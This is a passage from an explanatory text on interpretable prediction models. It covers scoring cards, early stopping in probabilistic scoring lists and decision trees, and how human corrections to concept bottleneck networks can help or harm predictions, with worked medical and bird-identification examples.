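| All | 82 of 1,000 | 56 of 1,000 |

The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups. Yet a score based only on vaccination would add points for it, because vaccinated people are mostly old and end up in hospital more often. A score that also includes age would subtract points for vaccination. Both scores are accurate descriptions of their own calculations, and both can predict better than guessing.

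Short scores are especially likely to give a feature a misleading sign, because removing one feature changes the meaning of those that remain. A penalty on the number of features, like the one in RiskSLIM, could remove age and so reverse the sign for vaccination. Designers can forbid the wrong sign, as the lending model does. The card will then look sensible, but a sign that designers required is not new evidence for the medical opinion it agrees with. If a clerk has wrongly recorded that a woman was vaccinated, correcting the entry and redoing the sum gives the prediction she should have had. But if the record is right and the card adds a point for vaccination, skipping next year's vaccine to lose the point would be a bad mistake.

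## Checking features one at a time and stopping early

The order of the rows on a scoring card doesn't affect the total, but it matters to the person filling in the card if some checks cost more than others and she can sometimes stop early. In thyroid data that Hanselle and colleagues use, recording a patient's age costs $1 and the most expensive blood test costs $22.75. Suppose a clinic has one check at each of these prices, and either would settle half of all cases. If every patient gets the cheap check first, only half need the expensive one, and the average cost is $12.38 per patient. In the reverse order, the average is $23.25.

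Stopping early is harmless when the remaining checks cannot change the result. The man whose chest hurt on the stairs reached three points, the Marburg Heart Score's threshold, after four questions, so his doctor could have skipped the fifth. With most scores, though, a user who wants to save time has to stop while the result could still change.

### Lists and trees with early exits

A rule list, or decision list, stops at the first rule whose condition holds, and that rule gives the prediction. One such list uses only three rules to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The order of the rules matters because someone who meets the conditions of two rules gets the prediction of whichever comes first. In the additive programs that Xu and colleagues describe, by contrast, every condition that holds contributes to the prediction.

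A fast-and-frugal tree is a chain of questions in which at least one answer to each question ends the process. Green and Mehr published an example in 1997 for deciding which patients with suspected heart trouble should go to a coronary care unit. The doctor first looks for a particular change in the heart's electrical trace and sends any patient who has it to coronary care. If the change is absent, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main complaint, and if it isn't, the patient gets a regular bed. The remaining patients go to coronary care if they have any of five other risk factors, and otherwise get a regular bed.

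The same tree could be a scoring system with four points for the electrical change, two for chest pain, one for having any of the five factors, and a threshold of three. Each number is larger than all the later ones together, so later answers can't outweigh an earlier one, and stopping at an exit gives the same decision as asking every question. The drawback is that a patient with the electrical change goes to coronary care however reassuring the other findings are. The designer also has to choose which answer to each question leads to an exit. A tree whose first exit leads to coronary care will tend to send too many patients there, while one whose first exit leads to a regular bed will tend to miss more sick patients.

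### A probability after every check

Hanselle and colleagues designed the probabilistic scoring list for cases where the remaining features could still change the answer but may not be worth checking. The list has three parts: features in a fixed order, a whole number of points for each, and a table of probabilities. The table has an entry q(k, T) for every stage k and total T. This is the estimated chance that a case is positive if its first k features add up to T. Stage 0 comes before any checks, and its entry is simply the share of all cases that are positive. Within a stage, a higher total must never have a lower probability:

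if T < T′, then q(k, T) ≤ q(k, T′)

Without this condition, finding a sign of disease could lower a patient's estimated risk. Hanselle and colleagues expect users to reject such a model as inconsistent. The condition applies only within a stage, so the same total can mean a different probability after three checks than after four.

After each check, the user adds any points, looks up the probability, and stops if it is high or low enough to act on. She has to set the probabilities at which she stops herself, according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a sick patient is M times as bad as a false alarm, she should dismiss a patient only when the probability of disease is at most 1/(M + 1). If M is 10, that limit is about 9 per cent.

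Hanselle and colleagues illustrate the format with four unnamed features. Each column of the table gives the probabilities after checking one more feature, and the number in brackets is what that feature adds to the total if present.

| Total | Before any check | After f3 (+1) | After f1 (−2) | After f2 (+1) | After f4 (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | | | | 0.9 |
| 3 | | | | | 0.9 |
| 2 | | | | 0.9 | 0.7 |
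| 1 | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| −1 | | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| −2 | | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose a case has f3. The total is 1 and the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The next check finds f1 absent. The total stays at 1, but the probability rises to 0.6, because f1 would have counted against a positive result. Then f2 turns out to be present, which raises the total to 2 and the probability to 0.9.

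### What a fourth check can change

A user who accepts a probability of 0.9 stops there. If she continues and finds f4 absent, the total is still 2, but the probability in the last column is only 0.7. A user who needs a probability of at least 0.8 to act would therefore act after three checks but not after four.

A user who stops early can also miss a later rise in the probability. A case without f3 has a probability of 0.2 after the first check, but it ends with three points and a probability of 0.9 if f1 is absent and both f2 and f4 are present. The 0.2 can still be accurate, because it covers everyone without f3, including the few who would end at 0.9. If it is accurate, one in five people without f3 is positive, and a user who stops because 0.2 seems low loses the chance to find out which ones.

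The drop from 0.9 to 0.7 is harder to interpret, because a total of 2 covers different groups of people at the two stages. After three checks, the only way to have 2 points is to have f3 and f2 without f1. After four checks, there are three ways: f3 and f2 alone, f4 alone, or all four features. The table gives all these people a probability of 0.7, since Hanselle and colleagues assume that everyone with the same total at the same stage has the same chance of being positive. They call this a compromise. A separate estimate for each combination of features would often rest on very few patients.

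The compromise can leave a user who makes the fourth check with a worse estimate than one who stops after three. Of the people with 2 points after three checks, those who have f4 move up to 4 points, where the probability is again 0.9. If both figures are exact, the people without f4 must also have a probability of 0.9, because the whole group averaged 0.9 before the check. Their estimate falls to 0.7 because the table averages them with people who have quite different features. The table rounds to one decimal place, so part of the fall could be real, but a user can't tell how much.

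The stopping rule also depends only on the current probability, not on whether the next check could change the decision. With 1 point after three checks, the probability is 0.7, and checking f4 will move it to either 0.6 or 0.9. A doctor who treats anyone above 0.5 would treat this patient in both cases, so she has no reason to do the fourth check, even if she had planned to continue until the probability reached 0.9.

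### Choosing the next feature

The learning procedure starts with an empty list. At each stage, it tries every remaining feature with every allowed number of points and adds the combination that leaves the least uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by expected entropy:

E = Σ (N_T / N) · H(q_T)

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

N is the number of training cases, N_T is the number with total T, and q_T is the probability for that total. H reaches its maximum of 1 when the probability is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the outcome is certain.

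The first three columns of probabilities are enough to calculate this for the first check. Before any checks, the entropy is 0.88. The probabilities imply that half of all cases have f3, and checking it first lowers the expected entropy only to 0.85. They also imply that 62.5 per cent of cases have f1. About 14 per cent of these are positive, compared with 57 per cent of the rest, so checking f1 first would lower the expected entropy to 0.74. The procedure would have put f1 first, so the table is best read as an illustration of the format. The number of points for the first feature doesn't affect the comparison, since any nonzero number divides the cases in the same way. Hanselle and colleagues give the first feature the largest number allowed and set the points for later features relative to it.

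A procedure like this is called greedy because it takes the best next step and never changes earlier ones. To see how much this loses, Hanselle and colleagues compared the greedy list for chest pain with every possible list that used one, two or three points per feature, and the greedy list did well. On a small breast cancer dataset, other lists beat it at some lengths. But perhaps no single list could have been best at every length, because the best pair of features may not include the best single feature.

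A measurement such as blood glucose needs a cut-off before it can be a yes/no feature. On the two datasets where the researchers compared methods, choosing the cut-off while building the list worked better than fixing it in advance. The procedure could then take account of the features already on the list.

### From totals to probabilities

The simplest estimate of the probability that a patient with a given total is positive is the share of training patients with that total who were positive. But a higher total may have a lower share by chance. Suppose 12 of 40 patients with two points are positive, or 30 per cent, but only 2 of 10 patients with three points, or 20 per cent. Hanselle and colleagues use two methods to correct this. Isotonic regression finds the probabilities that best fit the outcomes without falling as the total rises. Here it merges the two groups and gives both 28 per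 cent (14 of 50). Beta calibration fits a smooth curve.

Adding a feature usually increases the number of possible totals, which leaves fewer patients at each one. A share of 30 per cent is a much less reliable estimate when it comes from ten patients than from a hundred. Hanselle and colleagues therefore calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a cautious range for the true probability. At a confidence level of 95 per cent, the interval runs from 7 to 65 per cent for three positives in ten, and from 21 to 40 per cent for 30 in a hundred. They widen the intervals further as the number of totals grows, so that all the intervals at a stage are likely to contain their true probabilities at the same time.

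In a list learned from the chest-pain data, no patient had seven points after four checks, so the range for that total came entirely from neighbouring totals. From the sixth check on, no total had a range wholly above 50 per cent, so the list could never predict heart disease with high confidence. A further check can thus move a patient's estimate towards 0 or 1 while making it less reliable. A cautious doctor can allow for this by dismissing a patient only if the upper end of the range is below the limit she has set.

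### Tests on chest pain and other data

The chest-pain data came from 1,199 patients aged 35 or over who had seen one of 74 family doctors. A panel that reviewed six months of records judged coronary disease to be the cause of the pain in 135 of them. Hanselle and colleagues divided the patients at random 100 times, each time learning a list from two-thirds and testing it on the rest. The lists improved with each feature up to the fifth but hardly at all after that. The first five features the procedure picked from the full data were the five in the Marburg Heart Score. The score's developers had worked with data from the same study, so this match is weaker evidence for the procedure than it would be if the data were independent.

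The researchers judged the probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative), where lower is better. For an estimate of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the patient has the disease and 0.81 if not. On the chest-pain data, the lists scored about as well as logistic regressions on the same features, although the regressions could use any weights and the lists could use only small whole numbers.

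The lists did worse than logistic regression on two smaller datasets, one of 116 people in a breast cancer study and one of 583 liver patients. Their scores also fell as the lists grew longer. Logistic regression did about as badly when the researchers removed its penalty on large weights, so the likely cause is overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training data. Even a model with a few whole numbers can overfit if it has to estimate many probabilities from 116 people.

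More data didn't always solve the problem. On about 20,000 records of Californian house prices, the lists also got worse after the fifth feature. Hanselle and colleagues suggest the opposite cause here, that the lists may have been too rigid. If a sixth feature should count for only a tenth of a point, the list has to give it at least one whole point, so leaving it out may be better. In that case, stopping after five features improves the estimate as well as saving money.

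Another test counted missing a sick patient as ten times as bad as a false alarm and used the upper end of a 50 per cent range. On the chest-pain data, each added feature up to the fifth reduced the total penalty for mistakes. On the breast cancer and liver data, the lists treated every patient as positive however many features they included. That may have been sensible, since the logistic regression did worse on the breast cancer data when it classed some patients as negative. But a clinic that followed such a list would have paid for tests that didn't change any decisions.

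Hanselle and colleagues measured savings directly by comparing the lists with decision trees on two data sets that give a price for each feature. On data from 345 people who had blood tests for liver problems, the lists' estimates improved with every added feature, while the trees gave worse probabilities at the higher costs. On the larger thyroid data set, the two did about equally well with few features, but the lists deteriorated more with many.

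Neither comparison fully tests early stopping, because the lists stopped before their set length only if the probability reached exactly 0 or 1. The learning procedure also doesn't account for price, so it may put a $22.75 blood test ahead of a $1 question that is almost as informative. Hanselle and colleagues leave prices to future work, along with what a user should do when a feature is unavailable.

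The lists can also rank people, for example on a waiting list. Everyone starts tied, and each check breaks some of the ties. A clinic with ten appointments can stop once it knows which ten patients come first, without ranking the rest.

### More than two outcomes

Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues (2026), in *MSL*, extend the idea to choices among several outcomes. Each outcome has its own total, as in the iris model, but the user can stop after any check and choose the outcome with the highest total so far. In their example, the model predicts a footballer's position from career statistics.

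| Position | Starting points | Many shots | Long playing time | High share of successful passes | Many headed duels won | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Midfielder | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Defender | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Goalkeeper | 0 | −3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

A player who takes many shots has 2 points as a forward, 3 as a midfielder, 1 as a defender and −3 as a goalkeeper. To turn these totals into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each and divides by the sum of the results. This gives a 66 per cent probability that he is a midfielder. If he also wins many headed duels but has none of the other three features, he ends with 4 points as a forward and 3 as a midfielder, and the probability that he is a forward is 67 per cent. Stopping after the first check would therefore have classified him as a midfielder,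 whereas the full set of checks classifies him as a forward.

This version needs no table of probabilities, but it ignores any information a "no" provides. In the four-feature list, finding f1 absent raised the probability from 0.4 to 0.6 although the total stayed the same. In the football list, the probabilities depend only on the totals, so finding that a player is short doesn't lower his estimated probability of being a goalkeeper.

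Each stage of the list keeps the features and points of the stage before, so a user can carry her totals forward. The lists were generally somewhat less accurate than the models Heid and colleagues compared them with, which could choose new features and points at every length. *Learning decision catalogues for situated decision making*, by Heid, Hanselle and colleagues, covers the more general problem of learning collections of models that fit together in this way.

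In a small study for the football paper, 31 people recruited online each guessed the positions of ten players. They were right 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 83 per cent for a list at its twelfth stage. The participants relied on what they knew about football, while the list had learned from other players in the same data. They also worked without the list, so the study can't show whether people would use one well or stop at sensible points. *Human-AI Co-Construction of Interpretable Predictive Models*, by Heid, Kornowicz and colleagues, addressed that question more directly. Seven academic advisers built their own lists and judged students' chances of success with and without one, but seven people are too few to settle the question.

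### Two meanings of "sequential"

Kim and colleagues ask for "sequential steps", meaning steps that a person can follow in order. Hanselle and colleagues add the option of stopping before the last step. A model can have sequential steps without allowing early stopping, and the case for human-executable models requires only the sequential steps.

*Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) shows how different the two are. It explains a weighted sum by adding its weights one at a time. In its example, the sum predicts a child's age as 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, all on standard scales. With no features, the average squared error is 2.04. Adding height first lowers the error to 1.13, and then adding weight lowers it to 0.25. Adding weight first raises the error to 4.74, because heavier children are usually older and the model subtracts for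 weight, but then adding height still brings it to 0.25.

If a reader checks every feature, the order affects only how easy the explanation is to follow. Someone who stopped after weight would predict less accurately than if she had used no features, because the number for weight was meant to be combined with height. A probabilistic scoring list avoids this problem by giving separate probabilities for each stage.

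AnalyticScore, the Stanford marking system, works like the full sum. A teacher can check its 15 labels in any order and correct any of them, and the mark depends on all of them. The software could save some work by stopping once the remaining statements can no longer change the mark. But a student would then get no labels for those statements, and one of them might describe the idea she needs to learn.

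Stopping early can also make a mistake harder to correct. Suppose a doctor using the four-feature list stops at 0.9, and a colleague later finds that f2 was absent. The total falls from 2 to 1 and the probability to 0.7, so the doctor would not have stopped. Someone now has to check f4, and the patient may already have gone home. With a completed card, the colleague would only have to redo the sum.

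## Letting a person replace the result of a step

When a doctor corrects an answer on a scoring card, she can see from the card how many points the total changes by. Most neural networks don't allow this kind of correction. If a network that identifies birds in photographs gets the colour of a wing wrong, a birdwatcher can't enter the right colour, because the network's internal numbers have no names. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that allows such corrections, because it first predicts named concepts, such as "the wing is red", and then predicts the outcome from them.

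### A network with named values in the middle

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. If x is the photograph, g the part of the network that predicts the concepts and f the part that predicts the species, then

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here ĉ is a list of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, with one for each concept, and ŷ is the prediction. An intervention on a set S of concepts produces a new list,

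ĉᵢ(S) = cᵢ if concept i is in S, and ĉᵢ if it is not

where cᵢ is the person's value. The new prediction is f(ĉ(S)). The network doesn't process the photograph again, so the photograph affects the new prediction only through the concepts that the person left alone.

Training requires examples for which someone has recorded the concepts as well as the outcome. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, lists three ways to use them. In independent training, f learns from the recorded concepts and never receives g's predictions. A person's correction then gives f the kind of input it was trained on, but a predicted value such as 0.6 is new to it. In sequential training, the designer trains g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's habits, including its mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

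(loss on the species) + λ × (loss on the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. This allows g to adjust its concept values in any way that helps f, provided that the concept loss stays small.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks and improved when the researchers replaced mispredicted concepts with the recorded values. But some corrections made some models less accurate, and much of the later research has been about why.

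### What a 0.6 can hide

Suppose two species of bird both have red wings. A jointly trained network gives "the wing is red" a value of 0.9 for the northern species and 0.6 for the southern one, and f predicts the northern species if the value is above 0.75. Both values are above one half, so the network always gets both the concept and the species right. A birdwatcher looking at a southern bird reads the 0.6 as uncertainty and replaces it with 1, because the wing is clearly red. The prediction changes to the northern species, which is wrong, because the value also encoded the species and her correct entry erased that information.

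This extra information is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage about the outcome by the condition

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Ĉᵢ is the network's value for a concept, Cᵢ is the true label and Y is the outcome. If the two species are equally common, the true label reveals nothing about which of them is in the photograph, since it is 1 for both. The network's value reveals one bit, enough to settle the matter. A value can also leak information about another concept, for instance if the number for the wing depends on the shape of the beak.

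Huang, Lai and Yue give an example in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* that suggests something like this happens in practice. In a photograph of a hummingbird, they masked the parts that certain concepts describe. The network's values for several of those concepts rose instead of falling, and two of the four concepts shown became wrong, yet the network still named the species correctly. This one example is consistent with leakage but doesn't prove it, because the network could have recognised the bird from concepts that the mask did not affect.

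Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, recount earlier findings that a model with a great many concepts can be accurate even if the weights that produce its concept values are random. Random weights scramble the information in the image without destroying it, and if there are enough values, f can learn to unscramble it. Each value would still have a name, such as "striped tail", but the name would be unrelated to the value. AnalyticScore's three labels per statement can hold much less hidden information than a decimal can.

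### Rounding the values to yes or no

One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. Both red-winged species then get a 1, so a birdwatcher who enters 1 does not change the prediction. But f can no longer give the two species different predictions unless they differ in another concept.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of model. The table gives its results on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that most studies of these models use. The leakage score measures unintended information within single concepts, and lower is better.

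| Concept values | Training | Species identified correctly | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Independent | 64.4% | 3.8 |
| Yes/no | Joint | 65.0% | 4.3 |
| Decimal | Independent | 63.9% | Not given |
| Decimal | Joint | 70.8% | 4.7 |
| Decimal, with a penalty on leakage | Joint | 72.7% | 2.0 |

Decimal values improved accuracy on the birds only in joint training, where g can learn to encode extra information about the species in them. This suggests that the improvement came from leakage. However, on a collection of animal photographs, decimals also beat yes/no values by 1.6 percentage points in independent training, so they can help in other ways, perhaps by representing uncertainty.

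Rounding reduced the leakage score only from 4.7 to 4.3, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A yes/no value can still leak information if the network's mistakes follow a pattern, for example if it outputs "not red" for most southern birds.

Galliamov and colleagues then replaced randomly chosen groups of concepts with their true values, a few groups at a time. The yes/no models started out less accurate and improved slowly at first, but they did well once most concepts were correct. The jointly trained decimal models became less accurate partway through, as one would expect from the southern bird example, while those with the penalty improved steadily.

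The penalty discourages the concepts from retaining information about the image that isn't needed to predict the outcome, but it's unclear whether this is why the penalty works. When Galliamov and colleagues measured how much information about the image the models retained, the ordinary models had discarded more than the penalised ones. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result.

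### The case for letting information through

Rounding lowers accuracy when the list of concepts omits something the outcome depends on. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. He argues that most real lists have such gaps, because nobody can foresee or afford to label every relevant concept, so a useful model needs another way to get the missing information.

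He tested this on the birds with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A hybrid model, which adds to the concepts 500 unnamed numbers whose content is set during training, identified 73.3 per cent. It predicted the 22 concepts about as well as the independent model did.

Critics say this defeats the purpose of the design. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2026) points out that a value can predict its concept accurately and still contain other information, so naming the values does not by itself restrict what passes through them. Espinosa Zarlenga sorts critics' complaints into three kinds: corrections may have unpredictable effects, the concepts no longer account for the prediction, and the hidden information may include shortcuts that are unfair or that fail in new settings.

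His answer to the complaint about corrections is experimental. Some leaky models do ignore corrections, but he could make them respond by adding a term to the training:

L_int = average loss on the outcome when every concept has its true value

This rewards f for making good use of the correct concepts when it is given them. With a heavy weight on this term, hybrid models that had barely reacted to corrections improved as he corrected more concepts. He also took an ordinary network and overwrote 22 of its internal numbers with the true concepts during part of the training. Nothing else in the training specified what those numbers should mean, but they came to track the concepts fairly well, with an average area under the curve of 0.81.

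To show that the concepts still matter in the hybrid model, he compared the hybrid model's five largest weights for each species with those of the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. A hybrid model trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

This comparison leaves out the other 517 weights. Many small weights on unnamed numbers can together outweigh five large ones, and the accuracy figures suggest that they often do. The hybrid model must have been right where the independent model was wrong on at least a quarter of all the test photographs, although both models had the same 22 concepts. A person who asks why the hybrid model chose a species will therefore often get an answer that omits what decided the choice. The unnamed numbers keep the model from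 being traceable in Kim and colleagues' sense.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions if its concepts are incomplete. That is true if the aim is to explain why a bird belongs to its species, but the aim here is to explain why the model made its prediction. A model that uses only 22 yes/no concepts misidentifies more birds, but those 22 values fully explain every prediction it makes, including the wrong ones. He also thinks the same partial explanation is more useful from an accurate model than from an inaccurate one. A birdwatcher would probably agree, but a student contesting a mark needs to know that nothing outside the explanation affected it.

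He sets aside the complaint about shortcuts because all neural networks can learn them. But people choose a concept bottleneck partly to see what a prediction is based on, and a shortcut among 500 unnamed numbers is as hard to find as one in any other network.

### Two mistakes that cancel out

Even without leakage, correcting one step can make the final result wrong. Suppose a scoring system adds two points for feature A, subtracts two for feature B, and classifies a total of one or more as positive. A patient has both features, but the record shows neither, so the total is zero, the same as if both were recorded. If a person corrects only feature A, the total rises to two and the result wrongly changes to positive.

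| Features entered | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Negative, correct |
| A only | 2 | Positive, wrong |
| B only | −2 | Negative, correct |
| A and B | 0 | Negative, correct |

The two omissions cancel, so the original result was right. If a doctor notices A, adds it and stops, the record becomes more accurate but the prediction becomes wrong. If she had noticed B first, the result would have stayed right throughout her corrections. The same problem can arise when every feature adds points, because a missed feature can cancel one that someone has recorded by mistake.

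Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study such cases in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

R(S) is the average loss after those corrections, and R(∅) is the average loss before any. The harm is partial if S leaves out some concepts. People will rarely check hundreds of concepts, so corrections will usually be partial, but L_int rewards the model only for its predictions when all the concepts are right.

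Verghese and colleagues also examine the conditions under which Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign. The condition he calls sufficiency requires the unnamed part of the model, R, to contain whatever the input X reveals about the outcome beyond the true concepts C:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The other condition, localisation, requires the information about each concept to be stored in that concept's own value, where a person can correct it. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can meet the localisation condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, yet still do arbitrarily great harm when someone corrects it. If the model mispredicts a concept in 1 per cent of cases, for instance, the shortfall in sufficiency can be as small as 0.08 bits. The harm has no upper limit because the theorem concerns predictions of a quantity, which can be wrong by any amount.

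For example, suppose a model misses a concept worth two points, and training has set its unnamed numbers to add two points in such cases to compensate. If a person then corrects the concept, the model counts the two points twice, because the correction doesn't change the unnamed numbers.

The theorem shows that the two conditions are not enough to certify a model as safe to correct. This doesn't contradict Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote the new paper and had already written that benign leakage cannot by itself guarantee that corrections work, since that also depends on f.

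To find out how often corrections do harm, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. When training included L_int, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved predictions on average. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections.

They then added a penalty for any single correction that raises the loss:

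L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4 per cent and hardly changed how many species the models got right.

The 91.2 per cent counts any stage at which the average loss rises, however slightly. The loss is a logarithmic penalty like the one in RiskSLIM. Even the worst stage raised it by only 0.0054 on average, enough to lower a typical probability of 50 per cent to about 49.7. But these are averages over all the test photographs, so the predictions for a few birds could have become much worse. Harm tended to be more common when the 50 concepts left out more of what distinguishes the species.

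### When less harm means less help

A model can avoid harmful corrections by giving all corrections little weight. In the example with features A and B, suppose the designer makes every correction count for only a tenth of its points. Adding A to the record then raises the total to 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the correction does no harm. But a patient who has only A, and whose record omits it, should have two points and a positive result. Correcting her record also gives a total of 0.2, so her result is still wrong even after the doctor has found the mistake.

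*When Lower Harm Misleads* tests whether this happens in trained models. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) separate the harm that corrections do, H, from the useful gain they bring, G, so that

loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G

Researchers trained models to classify breast lesions in ultrasound images as benign or malignant, using six groups of concepts from radiologists' standard vocabulary, such as a lesion's shape and margin. They trained one kind of model to minimise the average loss over the possible corrections for each image, and another to minimise the highest loss that any of those corrections produced. They then compared how the two kinds of model responded to corrections, starting both from the same uncorrected predictions.

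Training for the worst case reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced the useful gain by more. For models trained and tested on the largest image collection, harm fell by 0.039 and gain by 0.073, so the corrected predictions were worse by 0.034. A hospital that chose the model with less harm would have picked the less helpful one. The 21 comparisons reuse the same three collections and many of the same models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies.

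Harm can also fall because the model's predictions were worse before correction. Lai and colleagues repeated the bird experiment and confirmed that L_mono reduced the greatest partial harm in all 80 sets of concepts. But the models trained with it also had a higher loss in all 80, before, during and after correction. On average, the greatest harm fell by 0.0042. At the stages where it occurred, the loss before correction rose by 0.0111 and the loss after correction rose by 0.0069. The reduction in harm is the difference between these two increases, so harm fell even though the predictions got worse.

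Lai and colleagues took the models trained only with L_int, without the L_mono penalty, and multiplied the effect of every correction by a small factor, typically about 0.13. These models did no more partial harm than the ones trained with the penalty, and their predictions were better at every stage. Much of the penalty's benefit therefore seems to come from making the model respond less to a person's corrections.

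These differences are small too. The penalty changed the share of correctly identified birds by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A much lighter penalty gave 28 per cent of the full penalty's reduction in harm without making the partly corrected predictions worse. In the ultrasound study, the models predicted the concepts poorly. On the largest collection, always guessing the most common value would have done better for every group of concepts. When Lai and colleagues looked at 146 patients they had held back, the result was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

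Another approach is to update the rest of the model when a person corrects one concept. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with feature A also have feature B. When the doctor enters A, the model can subtract 1.6 points for the probable presence of B, which gives a total of 0.4 and the right result. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend this idea to the unnamed numbers of a hybrid model. For one concept and one unnamed number, the rule is

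new number = old number + (covariance / variance of the concept) × (corrected value − predicted value)

The model estimates the covariance for each image, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. If it is zero, the correction does not change the unnamed number. Marcou and colleagues report that when the list of concepts was incomplete, their models were more accurate than earlier ones and corrections still worked.

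The drawback is that a correction can also change steps the person has not checked. A patient with A but not B would also be wrongly given 0.4 points until the doctor entered that B was absent too. On an ordinary card, she can predict the effect of her correction from the printed points. Here she would also need to know which other values the model will change, and by how much.

### Who makes the corrections

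In all these experiments, a computer program made the corrections by inserting values from the dataset. This is a reasonable way to find out whether f uses the concepts, and it lets researchers test thousands of cases. But the program always has the recorded value and often corrects concepts in a random order. A person would start with whatever looked wrong to her, and she might hesitate or be mistaken.

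Inserting the recorded values can also reveal the answer. Marcou and colleagues point out that the 112 concepts researchers usually use for the bird photographs completely determine the species. In Galliamov and colleagues' study, each of the 50 kinds of animal in the collection has a fixed profile of 85 concepts. If a photograph shows only a zebra's head, a person correcting the concepts by eye could enter only what she could see, but a program that inserts the whole profile has in effect entered "zebra".

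The problem is clearest in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026). One model describes a photograph in ordinary sentences, software removes any names of species or categories, and a second model predicts the category from the remaining text. A person can easily read and edit this text. To test what they call human intervention, Cagliyan and colleagues took photographs from the 20 categories that the model most often got wrong, added to each description the phrase most strongly associated with the photograph's true category, and ran the second model again.

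| Photographs | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% | 12.2 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 62.3% | 75.2% | 13.0 |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% | 13.8 |

Cagliyan and colleagues describe no human participants, and only someone who already knew the category, and so didn't need the prediction, could have chosen the phrases. The phrases also describe the category in general, so they may mention something that isn't visible in the photograph. The gains show that the second model responds to an edited description. They don't measure how much the result would improve with edits from a botanical garden visitor who could describe a flower but not name it. A useful comparison would be to add phrases from a similar but wrong category, since someone who didn't know the right one could easily choose those.

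Shi and colleagues counted both the wrong predictions that their edits corrected and the correct ones that they made wrong. For every test image, they raised the values of the concepts that its labels listed as present. Accuracy on the birds rose from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent. The edits corrected 61 per cent of the wrong predictions (roughly 830 images) but made 10 per cent of the correct ones wrong (roughly 440). On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, they corrected 41 per cent of the wrong predictions and changed fewer than 3 per cent of the correct ones. Stronger edits did much more damage.

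When Shi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the concepts, accuracy on the birds fell to 53.5 per cent, so the edits worked because they raised the right concepts. But the labels may also have hinted at the image's true category. Shi and colleagues labelled the training images with object-detection software, checking only for concepts on the list for each image's true category. If they labelled the test images in the same way, every concept marked as present came from the right list. Shuffling would destroy this hint along with the meaning of the concepts, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The study's human participants rated explanations but did not correct any predictions.

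The ultrasound study used better labels. Two specialists with eight and nine years of experience described the images in one of the public collections without seeing the diagnosis, and a third with 16 years settled their disagreements. Inserting these labels shows what a model would predict given the considered opinion of three experts. A single doctor in a clinic would sometimes label an image differently, just as the seven people who labelled statements for AnalyticScore did not always agree. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections don't account for which concepts a doctor would choose to check, whether she would trust the model, or how long the work would take.

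A person's mistakes matter more when the model already predicts the concepts well. The networks that Galliamov and colleagues tested got about 95.6 per cent of the bird concepts right, or roughly five mistakes in a list of 112. A birdwatcher who filled in the whole list with 90 per cent accuracy would make about eleven. To improve the model's list, she would have to change only the values she had good reason to think were wrong.

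## Whether people carry out the steps correctly and notice errors

In those studies a computer program made the corrections. Other experiments have given models to people and measured three abilities. The first is running a model, which means working through its steps correctly to reach its prediction. The second is understanding the model well enough to state its rule or to say how a slightly different case would come out. The third is catching the model's mistakes, which means noticing that a prediction is wrong even after doing every step correctly. A person can have one of these abilities without the others.

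### A thousand people do the arithmetic

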